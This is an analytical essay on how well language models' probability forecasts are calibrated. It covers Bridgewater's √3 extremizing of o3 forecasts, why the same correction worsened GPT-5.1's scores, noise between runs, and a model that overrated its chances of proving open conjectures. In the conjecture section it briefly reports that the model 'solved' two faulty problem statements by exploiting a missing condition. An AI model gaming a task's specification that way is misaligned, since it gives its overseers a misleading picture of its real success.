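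After the correction, which is the last step, the system scored 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median forecast of human superforecasters and 0.1221 for o3 alone. The difference from the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). On a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price at 0.1106, but a mixture of the two did better than either.

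### Multiplying the log-odds by √3

The correction multiplies a forecast's log-odds by √3, or about 1.73. If p is the forecast and d the coefficient, the corrected forecast is

p̂ = pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ)

This is the same as raising the odds to the power d. A forecast of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1. Raising those odds to the power 1.73 gives about 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

Alur and colleagues call this Platt scaling, but it leaves out that method's second parameter, an offset added to the log-odds. The offset can remove a general lean towards "yes", such as the one Schoenegger and colleagues found in their twelve models. Bridgewater's version can't do this because it only pushes forecasts away from 50 percent. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses both parameters.

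Bridgewater's researchers took the coefficient, √3, from a theoretical paper on combining experts' forecasts instead of fitting it to known outcomes, to avoid tuning their system to the benchmark. This precaution is reasonable, because analysts are free to choose the coefficient and a good result may partly reflect a lucky choice. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post on the practice, raises this objection.

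The table shows the effect of different coefficients. A coefficient of 2.27 would have suited the system best on the 498 questions, and 4.28 is explained below. The last column gives the frequency above which multiplying by √3 lowers the expected Brier score. This frequency is the midpoint between the old forecast and the new one.

| Stated forecast | × √3 | × 2.27 | × 4.28 | √3 helps if events happen more often than |
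|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% | 56.8% |
| 60% | 66.9% | 71.5% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| 70% | 81.3% | 87.2% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| 80% | 91.7% | 95.9% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 99.3% | 99.99% | 93.9% |

As an example of the hedging they want to correct, Alur and colleagues say that models often give a forecast of about 60 percent to an event with a true probability of 85 percent. If models did this as a rule, a coefficient of √3 would be far too small, since it raises 60 percent only to 67. Raising 60 to 85 takes a coefficient of about 4.28, the ratio of the two log odds (1.735/0.405). The same coefficient would turn 80 percent into 99.7, a forecast that would be justified only if it were wrong on no more than about three such questions in a thousand.

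The best coefficient on the benchmark was 2.27, about half that. A forecaster who needs this coefficient says 68 percent when the chance is 85 percent. This is still a serious understatement, but on average much smaller than the one in the example.

### What the correction gained on ForecastBench

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections to the average of the ten forecasts, which scored 0.1140 uncorrected. Some corrections used a fixed value, √3. For others, the researchers fitted the settings to outcomes from either the other questions in the same benchmark or the older question set published by Halawi and colleagues.

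| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Learned on the same benchmark | Learned on the older questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight-line regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Log-odds extremizing differs from Platt scaling only in the order of the steps. It averages the log-odds of the ten forecasts and then multiplies, whereas Platt scaling here multiplies the log-odds of the ordinary average. Because extremizing needs ten separate forecasts, it can't use the supervisor's single revised number, so Bridgewater chose Platt scaling. Isotonic regression maps forecasts to observed frequencies with a step function that never decreases. It is more flexible than a single coefficient, but with a few hundred questions it probably fits more chance variation.

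Using √3 to push forecasts away from 50 percent improves the score by 0.0064, or 5.6 percent. That is more than the gain from averaging ten runs instead of using one (0.0042) and less than the gain from search (0.0090). Settings learned on the older questions produced only a little over half the gain from √3, which suggests that the right correction depends on the questions.

It isn't entirely clear how much of the final result is due to the correction. The report gives 0.1076 as the score of both the corrected average and the complete system, which includes the supervisor. Either the supervisor no longer improved the score once the correction was applied, or the corrected figure already includes the supervisor's work. In the second case, the correction alone would have lowered the score by 0.0049, from 0.1125 to 0.1076.

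The correction most improved forecasts between 60 and 80 percent, followed by those between 20 and 40 percent. Forecasts closer to 50 percent changed little, because any moderate coefficient moves them only slightly. The gain therefore came mainly from moderately confident forecasts that leaned the right way, and it does not show whether o3 used 50 percent as a default number.

Alur and colleagues say in a footnote that the correction barely changes forecasts near 0.5, but one example in their report seems to conflict with this. In it, a forecast moves from 0.497 to 0.381, which lowers the squared error by 0.102 on an event that didn't happen. Multiplying the log-odds of 0.497 by √3 gives only 0.495, and reaching 0.381 would take a coefficient of about 40.

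Log-odds extremizing could produce such a jump if the ten runs disagreed sharply. For example, nine forecasts of 55.1 percent and one of 1 percent average 49.7 percent, but averaging their log-odds and multiplying by √3 gives 38.3 percent. The single outlier pulls the final forecast well below 50 percent, even though the other nine were slightly above it. Even if that forecast is more accurate, the adjustment hasn't undone any hedging.

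### The bond index and the swimming record

Alur and colleagues quote two passages from o3's written reasoning as examples of hedging. Both passages concern questions with an information cutoff of July 21, 2024 and a resolution date of August 20, and in both cases the event in question happened.

The first question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would show a positive return over the month. o3's forecast was 60 percent. Its reasoning gives a historical base rate of about 61 percent for such months and an initial estimate of 62 percent, then lists reasons to go slightly lower: investors had already priced in a possible interest rate cut, the central bank might disappoint them, and summer trading was thin.

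This looks like an ordinary forecast near the base rate. One month of positive returns can't show that 60 percent was too low, and nothing in the extract supports a number like 85. If the real chance was 61 percent, the correction made the forecast worse, moving it from 1 point too low to 6 points too high.

The swimming example is better evidence. The question was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50 metres freestyle. o3 started from the 14 years the record had stood, which implied a chance of more than 99 percent that it would survive any given week. It lowered this to 98 percent to account for the Paris Olympics and a possible error on Wikipedia, the source used to settle the question. It then took off another point "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns" and answered 97 percent.

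This fits the definition of hedging, since the model's stated forecast is closer to 50 percent than its own estimate. It may also have counted the same risks twice. But if 98 percent was right, forecasting 97 adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Alur and colleagues also report that models often give 95 percent when the outcome is certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen, which adds 0.0025. Models do tend to shave a few points near the ends of the scale, but this is a much smaller change than lowering a forecast from 85 percent to 60.

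### Why an average of honest forecasts is too timid

Two forecasters each start at 50 percent for the same event. Each finds a different piece of evidence and correctly moves to 70 percent. Their average is also 70 percent, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would be more confident. Moving from 50 to 70 percent changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the two pieces are independent given how the event turns out, together they raise the odds to 49 to 9, a probability of about 84 percent.

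Neither forecaster hedged. The average is too low because it counts two pieces of evidence as one. The log-odds of 84 percent are twice those of 70 percent, so a coefficient of 2 gives the right answer here. With ten forecasters who each had a separate piece of evidence, the coefficient would be 10. If the two forecasters had read the same article, 70 percent would be right and the coefficient would be 1.

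How far to push a combined forecast away from 50 percent depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which the forecasts themselves don't reveal. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one and flips it, and it comes up heads, so the chance that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their joint forecast should be 2/3, but if each saw a different flip of the same coin and both flips came up heads, it should be 4/5. Each forecaster reports 2/3 in both cases.

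In Satopää and colleagues' general model, each forecaster sees part of a common pool of information. The best coefficient rises as the forecasters collectively know more and as their information overlaps less. They tested a formula based on this model on 123 geopolitical questions that 44 superforecasters had answered. The plain average scored 0.132 and the formula 0.123. They add that a superforecaster team's average forecast often needs little or no extremizing, because team members share what they know. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best way to combine them.

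In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give missing information and random error as the reasons. Near the ends of the scale, random errors have more room to move a forecast towards the middle than away from it, as with the six averaged forecasts in Halawi and colleagues' system. Suppose the evidence justifies 95 percent, and two people misjudge it by the same amount on the log-odds scale, one downwards to 72 percent and the other upwards to 99.3 percent. Their average is 86 percent. Baron and colleagues note that the median avoids this effect, and an average of log-odds arguably does too.

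Bridgewater's formula pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, but *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) says the push should be away from the prior probability, meaning the forecast one would make before seeing any particular evidence. The two are the same for an event that happens half the time. Otherwise, the two pushes can go in opposite directions. Suppose the prior is 20 percent and two forecasters each reach 40 percent on separate evidence. Together their evidence justifies 64 percent, but multiplying the log-odds of 40 percent by √3 gives 33 percent. The bond forecast has the same problem on a smaller scale. At 60 percent, it was slightly below its base rate of 61 percent, so a push away from the base rate would have lowered it to about 59 percent rather than raising it to 67 percent.

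### Where √3 comes from

The coefficient comes from this literature on honest forecasters. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) consider experts who estimate a quantity such as next year's economic growth. Each expert has some private information and reports the best estimate that information supports. The person who combines the estimates knows the prior but does not know how much the experts' information overlaps.

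Neyman and Roughgarden look for the rule with the best guaranteed performance however much the experts' information overlaps, as long as further information brings diminishing returns. They average the estimates and then extremize, multiplying the average's distance from the prior by a fixed factor. The factor should be 1 if all the experts know the same thing, and as large as the number of experts if each knows something different. The compromise with the best guarantee they can prove is about 1.29 for two experts and rises towards √3 as the number grows. With seven experts, the plain average is guaranteed to achieve at least 25 percent of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the information would. Extremizing raises the guarantee to 31 percent.

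For ten forecasts, the formula gives 1.62 rather than Bridgewater's √3, or about 1.73, a small difference in practice. The theorem also covers moving a forecast away from a known prior in a straight line, whereas Bridgewater multiplies log-odds around 50 percent. With a prior of 50 percent, the two methods give similar results for a forecast of 60 percent, but the straight-line rule would turn 80 percent into 102, so it can't be applied to probabilities without changes. The theorem's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to Bridgewater's version.

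Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem assumes that the experts report honest estimates without hedging, so √3 compensates only for what is lost in averaging. Bridgewater used it to address a different problem, that the individual forecasts were already too close to 50 percent before averaging. Using √3 improved the score, but it could have done so by correcting either problem.

### How much this leaves for hedging

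Bridgewater's figures allow a rough check of how much averaging could have pulled o3's forecasts toward 50 percent. Random error near the ends of the scale should make the mean forecast score worse than the median. In a survey of the general public on the same 498 questions, the mean scored 0.1586 and the median 0.1450, where lower is better. The gap was smaller for the superforecasters, at 0.1123 and 0.1110. For the ten runs of o3, the scores were 0.1140 and 0.1138, so this effect was negligible.

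The other possible loss, from pooling separate evidence, depends on how much the runs disagree. The average squared error of single forecasts equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of the forecasts around that mean. A single run scored 0.1182 and the mean scored 0.1140, so the variance is 0.0042, which means the runs typically lay only about 6 or 7 percentage points from their average.

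If each run was calibrated, then by Murphy's formula its Brier score was f(1 − f) minus the variance of its forecasts, where f is the share of events that happened. For f between 30 and 50 percent, that variance would be between 0.092 and 0.132. The best factor for stretching the mean forecast linearly would then be the variance of single runs divided by the variance of the mean, or between 1.03 and 1.05. This stretch would improve the Brier score by about 0.0002, compared with 0.0064 for the actual correction.

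The calculation is approximate because it assumes a straight-line stretch instead of the curved one Bridgewater used, but the gap is a factor of 30 or more. The ten runs came from the same model, could search the same sources, and mostly agreed. Pooling them can't have lost much information, so o3's single forecasts on these questions were probably too close to 50 percent before anyone averaged them. Alur and colleagues appear to be right about this, although fitting a coefficient to the single runs would have shown it more directly.

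The timidity may not be peculiar to language models. Alur and colleagues also fitted a coefficient to the superforecasters' median forecasts, and the best value was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the system. RLHF can't explain the superforecasters' value, but pooling could explain much of it. Their medians combined about eight answers per question, and people who follow different news and think differently have more separate information to pool than ten runs of o3, so pooling may explain little of the system's value.

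However, Satopää and colleagues found that superforecaster teams often needed almost no extremizing, so 1.72 looks high, perhaps because the superforecasters in Bridgewater's comparison shared less information than a team does. Another possible reason is that these questions turned out the way informed people expected more often than usual. Any sensible forecaster would then look underconfident on them, and the questions would also explain part of the 2.27.

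These two readings give a range for how much o3 itself kept forecasts too close to 50 percent. If the effects of pooling and hedging don't overlap and the questions were typical, nearly all of the 2.27 coefficient comes from o3, which gave about 68 percent when 85 percent was justified. If everything that made the superforecasters' forecasts look too close to 50 percent also applied to o3, the remaining coefficient is 2.27/1.72, or 1.32, and o3 gave about 79 percent when 85 percent was justified.

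The coefficients are not precise enough to choose between these. Learning the settings from the benchmark instead of fixing the coefficient at √3 improved the score by only 0.0005, so a wide range of coefficients scores nearly equally well, and Alur and colleagues give no margin of error for either 1.72 or 2.27. Both printed examples start on the same day in July 2024. If most of the benchmark's questions do too, those about share and bond prices will often have resolved together, and the 498 outcomes carry less information than 498 independent ones would. One good month for markets would make many mild "yes" forecasts look too cautious.

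Leaked answers could also have made the model appear to hedge. If a model gives a leaked answer only partial weight, its forecasts will fall on the correct side of 50 percent more often than their moderate probabilities imply. Despite the date limits, about 1.65 percent of the search results contained later information, such as a July 2025 share price returned for a query with a July 2024 cutoff. The effect was probably small, because when the researchers replaced the forecasts on the most affected questions with 50 percent, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

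Alur and colleagues didn't test the suggestion that RLHF may cause the timidity. They had no version of o3 from before its tuning, and the source they cite for the suggestion is a general survey of RLHF. They report that simple changes to the prompt were largely ineffective against the timidity. That might well happen if the timidity were a trained habit, but it would also happen if the timidity came from the questions. Whatever its cause, the timidity doesn't extend to every later model. Yuan and colleagues found that the same correction worsened the Brier score of their GPT-5.1 forecaster from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

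## GPT-5.1 and other recent models, 2026: when the same correction makes forecasts worse

Bridgewater researchers also worked with colleagues at MIT on a study in which the √3 correction made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse. The Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542, which is 1.7 percent worse. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved it to 0.1417, or by 6.6 percent. Yuan and colleagues tested these simpler methods for comparison with their own, which was meant to remove contradictions between forecasts of related events. They trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together, which improved the score by 9.3 percent.

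The loss of 0.0025 could be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues tested whether their own method beat each alternative, but not whether the corrected forecasts differed from the uncorrected ones. They used 1,587 test questions, 243 from prediction markets and 1,344 built from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. The two groups count equally, so each market question weighs about five and a half times as much as a dataset question. Some dataset questions differ only in their resolution date. Still, the correction did not reproduce the 5.6 percent gain that Bridgewater reported for o3.

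### What changed besides the model

The GPT-5.1 test used different questions, a different search setup and a different prompt from the o3 test. The examples Bridgewater printed from the o3 test date from July 2024, whereas GPT-5.1 answered questions that ForecastBench released between May 10 and July 5, 2026. GPT-5.1 searched through Perplexity, and its prompt included a warning that the scoring would be "rewarding precision and penalizing overconfidence". A single run of GPT-5.1 scored 0.1517, compared with 0.1182 for a single run of o3 on the earlier questions, so the new questions were probably harder.

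The most important difference may be what the researchers corrected. Bridgewater had applied the correction to an average of ten o3 forecasts. Yuan and colleagues describe their input as the first of ten runs in one place and as an ensemble mean in another. They probably corrected single runs, because the uncorrected score they use for comparison, 0.1517, comes from a single run.

### Why one run can need the opposite correction

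Random differences between runs spread forecasts out, even when the model hedges on average. Suppose that, given a model's evidence, half of the events have an 80 percent chance and the other half a 20 percent chance. Over many runs, the model averages 70 percent for the likely events and 30 percent for the unlikely ones, so it hedges by 10 points. But each run's forecast is 20 points above or below that average, which makes it either 90 or 50 percent for a likely event and either 50 or 10 percent for an unlikely one.

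Judged on one run per question, this model looks overconfident, because the events it gives 90 percent happen only 80 percent of the time. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 makes these forecasts worse, since it raises 90 percent to 98 and leaves 50 unchanged. Averaging many runs first produces forecasts of 70 percent for events that happen 80 percent of the time. The same correction raises those forecasts to 81 percent, which is almost exactly right.

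| Forecast used | Brier score before √3 | Brier score after √3 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Average of many runs | 0.170 | 0.160 |

A coefficient fitted to outcomes would be 0.63 for the single runs and 1.64 for the averages, even though both come from the same model and evidence. So a coefficient below 1 on single runs doesn't rule out hedging.

A gain from averaging doesn't show hedging either. If the model's runs averaged 80 percent for the likely events, averaging would still remove the noise and improve the score. The √3 correction would then push the forecasts too far, to 92 percent.

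### How much of GPT-5.1's error was noise

For GPT-5.1, the gap between the scores of a single run and the ten-run average is 0.0100, so its runs typically lay about 10 percentage points from their average, compared with 6 or 7 for o3. The correction therefore had more random variation to enlarge in single GPT-5.1 forecasts than in single o3 forecasts.

The correction widens differences between forecasts near the middle of the scale. If two runs give 55 and 65 percent, the corrected forecasts are 59 and 75, so a gap of 10 points becomes one of 16. Above about 76 percent and below about 24 percent, the correction shrinks small differences, because it pushes the forecasts closer together near the ends of the scale.

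Yuan and colleagues' consistency tests compared forecasts for an event and its opposite, which give two estimates of the same probability. In GPT-5.1's single runs, these estimates were typically about 22 percentage points apart. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared gap by 76 percent, compared with the 90 percent expected if the gap were entirely random, so most of it was noise. The √3 correction increased the squared gap by 61 percent.

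From this we can roughly estimate how the correction would have affected the average. If the correction also increased the squared noise in the original forecasts by 61 percent, the added noise would have worsened the Brier score by about 0.006. The score worsened by only 0.0025, so moving the underlying forecasts away from 50 percent would have improved it by about 0.0035. Correcting the ten-run average would then have improved its score slightly, from 0.142 to about 0.138.

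Yuan and colleagues did not publish a score for a corrected average, so nobody has checked this. The estimate could easily be off, because GPT-5.1 forecast the opposites less accurately than the original events (0.176 against 0.152), and the noise in the two sets of forecasts may have grown at different rates. But the correction's failure on single runs is weak evidence that GPT-5.1 had stopped hedging.

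### A sign of hedging in the same data

Another consistency test suggests that GPT-5.1 still gave moderate numbers too often. For 369 of the questions, Yuan and colleagues had sets of three or more outcomes whose probabilities should have added up to 100 percent but often did not. A pull towards 50 percent or ordinary noise could explain this.

Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error of these sums by only 21 percent, from 0.224 to 0.176, so noise accounts for about a quarter of the error. The rest persisted across runs, and is equivalent to sums that typically miss 100 percent by about 40 points. The √3 correction reduced the error by 5 percent, even though it made the gaps between opposites much larger.

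A general lean towards "yes" would also make the sums too large, but it would make both forecasts in a pair of opposites too high as well. After averaging, the systematic gap in those pairs was only about 8 points, or 4 for each forecast. At that rate, it would take about ten outcomes to produce a 40-point error. A pull towards 50 percent explains both results more easily, because it cancels out between opposites.

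Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the sums were above or below 100, so even this doesn't prove a pull towards 50. GPT-5.1 may also have looked for reasons why one outcome could happen without considering the others enough, which could explain the sums without any caution.

### Noise and artificial 50s in other systems

How much forecasts vary between runs depends partly on the software around the model. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) tested a system in which a model searches for up to ten steps and keeps a running record of its probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping the record reduced the typical variation between runs on market questions from 9.4 points to 3.0. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the variation rose slightly.

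Forecasts on individual questions can still vary widely between runs, so a single run may give a misleading impression. Murphy's system forecast five times whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecasts averaged 57 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In one run, the model went from 50 to 5 percent after its first search, rose to 65 after finding that Google Maps had changed the label, and ended at 28 after finding that WorldAtlas used static map images, which someone would have to edit by hand. The site did not make the change in time.

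Some forecasts of 50 percent come from software rather than a model. Murphy's system recorded 0.5 whenever a run failed. Kimi K2.5 submitted a forecast in 82.4 percent of its attempts at market questions with the running record, but in 6.2 percent without it. Murphy left those results out because the failures would have distorted the comparison. Had he plotted the recorded probabilities, they would have shown a large cluster at 50 percent that had nothing to do with hedging. The software also limited submitted forecasts to between 2 and 98 percent, so the model could not submit one closer to certainty.

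### Economic data, share prices and Polymarket

Murphy remarks that his model tends to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. He gives no figures for this, and there are two problems with treating it as direct evidence that the right correction depends on the kind of question.

In his main ForecastBench setup, Murphy forecast the DBnomics questions with a simple statistical method that looks for similar past cases, because Gemini handled seasonal data such as temperatures badly. The underconfidence may therefore come from that method and not from a language model. His correction for differences between sources also adds a separate constant to the log-odds for each source, which shifts forecasts towards "yes" or "no". The Polymarket forecasts described as "overconfident" may therefore have been too high rather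 than too far from 50 percent.

Murphy's tests give little sign that the averaged Gemini forecasts as a whole needed correcting in either direction. One method could pull the average of several runs towards 50 percent, but it worked best with no pull. Platt scaling, which can move forecasts either towards or away from 50 percent, brought no clear overall gain. On market questions, however, the system saw the current market price, so its forecasts there partly reflected the traders' judgment.

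The base rates he reports for ForecastBench show more clearly why the mix of questions matters. Swimming world records went unbroken in 99 percent of cases, and the number of conflict events recorded for a country almost never rose tenfold. Share prices were higher at the later date in 58 percent of cases. All the systems he compared did about as well as chance on share prices.

Suppose a cautious model gives a tenfold rise in conflict a 5 percent chance when the real chance is practically zero. The √3 correction lowers the forecast to 0.6 percent and improves the Brier score by about 0.0025. If the model answers a share-price question with the base rate of 58 percent, the correction raises the forecast to 64 percent and worsens the expected score by about 0.0032. The correction will therefore look good on a benchmark with many near-certain questions and bad on one with many share-price questions,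 even if the model behaves the same way on both.

### What the Polymarket scores show about direction

Li and colleagues also compared kinds of questions, using four Claude models and two Qwen models that had no access to news. They report Brier scores for each category, but not calibration or the distribution of stated probabilities. The table shows the larger categories for events that resolved from mid-2025 onwards. One Claude model has slightly fewer questions in each row because some of its answers were unreadable.

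| Category | Questions | Four Claude models | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.123–0.166 | 0.210 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164–0.176 | 0.203 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159–0.190 | 0.274 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.165–0.219 | 0.220 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195–0.208 | 0.229 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198–0.202 | 0.248 |

The Claude models did best on weather in this table, but they weren't necessarily better calibrated there. If most weather questions resolve "no", a forecaster who knows only that base rate will also score well. Li and colleagues compared the models with a constant base-rate forecast over all the questions together, but not within each category, so we can't tell how much of the difference between categories comes from the models.

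A Brier score above 0.25 shows that forecasts are too bold, though a lower score doesn't usually show whether they are too bold or too timid. Pulling informative forecasts towards 50 percent can bring their score close to 0.25, but not above it. If the score is above 0.25, the best straight-line correction moves every forecast more than halfway to 50 percent. Qwen 7B, a small model, scored 0.264 on the 1,498 questions that had resolved by the end of 2024, with a 95 percent interval from 0.251 to 0.277. Its forecasts on those questions were too bold overall, regardless of how individual answers looked, and it would have scored better by answering 50 percent every time.

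The Claude results are harder to interpret. On questions that had resolved by the end of 2024, the four models scored between 0.196 and 0.220, slightly worse than on the later ones. Their training data ran well past those events, and a model that recalled and reported the outcomes would have scored close to zero. The models may never have learned the results of obscure markets, or they may have answered as if the events were still to come. In either case, a moderate probability for a past event doesn't necessarily show that the model was avoiding commitment.

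For the Opus predictions, the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration was 0.023 on the older events and 0.012 on the newer ones, so the model's probabilities matched the outcomes better when it could not have known them. Partial memories of the older events could have this effect if they made the model confident in a wrong answer, or if the model gave a correct memory too little weight. The published figures fit both explanations, but correcting the first problem would mean moving forecasts toward 50 percent, and correcting the second would mean moving them away from it.

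### Does longer reasoning make models bolder?

In their survey, Xu and colleagues say that leading models give events on prediction markets higher probabilities than the outcomes justify, and that versions with more reasoning are worse calibrated. They say this is because extended deliberation raises confidence without adding evidence. Li and colleagues cite a related result from KalshiBench, a 2025 test by Lukas Nel on 300 questions from the exchange Kalshi. In that test, the leading models were systematically overconfident, and most scored worse than the base rate.

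The proposed mechanism is plausible. A model with no new information can keep producing arguments, and it may count several versions of one argument as independent support. It would then be adding the same evidence to its log-odds more than once.

The survey's measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, ignoring their direction. The higher value for the reasoning versions shows that they were worse calibrated, but not that their forecasts were too far from 50 percent. Probabilities that are too high can also come from a lean towards "yes", like the one in the twelve models of 2023. To show that longer reasoning is the cause, researchers would have to vary how much one model reasons about the same questions and evidence, then compare how far its forecasts lie from 50 percent with how often the events happen.

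The o3 results are also evidence against a general rule, because the model reasoned at length and its averaged forecasts were still too close to 50 percent. It could search for news, while the models in Li and colleagues' study could not. Long reasoning may affect forecasts differently when it includes new evidence than when the model works only from memory.

### Current accuracy and a single chat answer

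The best systems now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters on some benchmarks. Murphy reproduces the ForecastBench leaderboard of April 20, 2026, which uses a rescaled Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Higher scores are better, and always answering 50 percent earns 50 points. The superforecasters' median forecast led with 70.9 points, ahead of the best automated system, Cassi, with 67.9. Murphy's own system scored 71.0, with an interval from 68 to 74, on 400 questions from October and November 2025. The comparison between his system and the superforecasters is approximate because they answered different questions, and the leaderboard has changed since.

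Much of this accuracy comes from other forecasters. On the same leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.8 without searching, because its prompt contained the crowd's forecast. In Murphy's tests, his full system scored 73.3 on the unadjusted scale, while a program with no language model that only repeated market prices and base rates scored 69.9. On market questions alone, the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

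These results are weak evidence about whether an ordinary chat answer is hedged. Someone who asks a chat model for a probability usually gets the answer from one run, with no market price or statistical correction and often no thorough search. The full system can match expert forecasters even when a single answer from the model inside it is too close to 50 percent, too extreme or noisy.

The noise matters most when someone corrects a single answer by hand. If a chat model's forecast is 70 percent, the √3 rule raises it to 81 percent. But if the model's runs vary as much as GPT-5.1's did, its average over many runs could easily be 60 or 80 percent. Asking the same question in several new chats and averaging the answers is a safer first step, and on Yuan and colleagues' questions it helped where the correction did not. However, if the model hedges in every chat, the average will be hedged too,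 and only a record of outcomes on similar questions can show by how much.

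## A model's odds of proving open conjectures, 2026: 50 percent as a default answer

A forecast near 50 percent can also be far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. Its forecasts for the 87 problems the researchers counted averaged 62 percent, which implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

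| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The researchers left out 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, and five turned out to have faulty statements. The model "solved" two of the faulty ones by taking advantage of a missing condition. In one, it set a parameter to zero, which left an equation that any function satisfies. Including all 100 problems changes the result little, with 13 solutions against an average forecast of 62 percent.

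Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, accepted a proof for each of the nine solutions. Some of the proofs assume geometric results because Lean's library doesn't yet contain them. If any of the nine failed a closer check, the model's forecasts would look even more overconfident.

### Why no forecast was below 50 percent

Khaitan and colleagues asked the model to list 100 conjectures, half little known and half somewhat better known, that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. The lower half of the scale is therefore empty, and the study doesn't show how the model would have rated problems it considered hopeless.

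The 50 percent minimum for the list probably produced much of the cluster. Of the 100 forecasts, 23 were exactly 50 percent and 22 were 55 percent. If problems that look hard are more common than problems that look easy, such a minimum will leave many forecasts at or just above 50. The model also had to list 100 problems, so it may have rated some at 50 only to fill the list as instructed.

Screening can also make forecasts look more overconfident than they would on an unselected set. Suppose a model considers 1,000 problems and has a 10 percent chance of solving each one. It rates its chances at 5 percent on 900 of them and 55 percent on the other 100. Its average rating is 10 percent, which is right. But a list of problems rated 50 percent or higher will contain only the 100 it overrated, and it will solve about ten of them. ChatGPT's ratings on its own list were much too high, but that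 could have happened in this way, so the results don't show that it would overrate its chances on problems somebody else had chosen.

### Why 50 percent was a bold answer

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. A constant forecast of 10 percent, the share of problems it solved, would have scored 0.093. Applying Murphy's decomposition to the five groups in the table gives a calibration penalty of about 0.267 and a resolution of only 0.010. Nearly all the avoidable error came from forecasts that were too high.

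A success rate of 10 percent means odds of about 1 to 9. To justify raising those to even odds, or 50 percent, a forecaster needs evidence about the particular problem that is roughly nine times as likely if the model can solve it as if it can't. The 50 percent forecasts in this study therefore implied a lot of knowledge about each problem. Nobody knew the success rate in advance, but problems that specialists have left open usually take more than a few weeks to solve.

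The model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction, which turns a problem into a simpler one, for a complete proof. Khaitan and colleagues describe this as one possible reason it overrated its chances. The problem it rated at 90 percent reduced to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

Extremizing would have made these forecasts worse, because all of them were at or above 50 percent and most of the attempts failed. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 would have raised the Brier score to roughly 0.42. A coefficient below 1 would have helped by moving the forecasts down towards 50 percent, but even a coefficient of zero, which sets every forecast to 50 percent, would have lowered the score only to 0.25.

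The forecasts needed an offset, which Bridgewater's version of Platt scaling lacks. Subtracting about 2.75 from every forecast's log-odds turns 52.5 percent into 7 percent and 82.5 percent into 23 percent, and the corrected forecasts add up to about nine expected solutions. But this offset was estimated from the results of these same forecasts, and a list of conjectures chosen in another way could need a very different one.

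### Did higher ratings mark likelier successes?

The ratings still seemed to carry some information. Their AUROC (also called AUC) was 0.714, while random ratings would give about 0.5. Pairing each of the 9 solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones makes 702 pairs, and the solved problem had the higher rating in about 501 of them, counting each tie as half.

The model solved four of the 17 problems rated at 75 percent or more (24 percent) and five of the other 70 (7 percent). Starting with the highest-rated problems would apparently help someone who has time for only a few.

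That advice is based on only nine successes, and they weren't independent. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so the nine solutions came from about six separate arguments. When the researchers resampled related problems in groups, the 95 percent interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5. Eight of the nine successes were also among the little-known conjectures.

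Effort could have influenced the ranking too. Khaitan and colleagues don't say how much work the model did on each problem. If it did more work on the problems it had rated highly, the ratings would have helped cause the results they predicted.

### People who say "fifty-fifty"

People also give 50 percent to unlikely events. When surveys asked about risks such as dying of breast cancer, suspiciously many respondents answered 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, attributed this to open-ended questions, which make respondents come up with a number themselves. Some people apparently wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying they had no idea. In two studies, the excess of 50s vanished when the question included a scale of possible answers.

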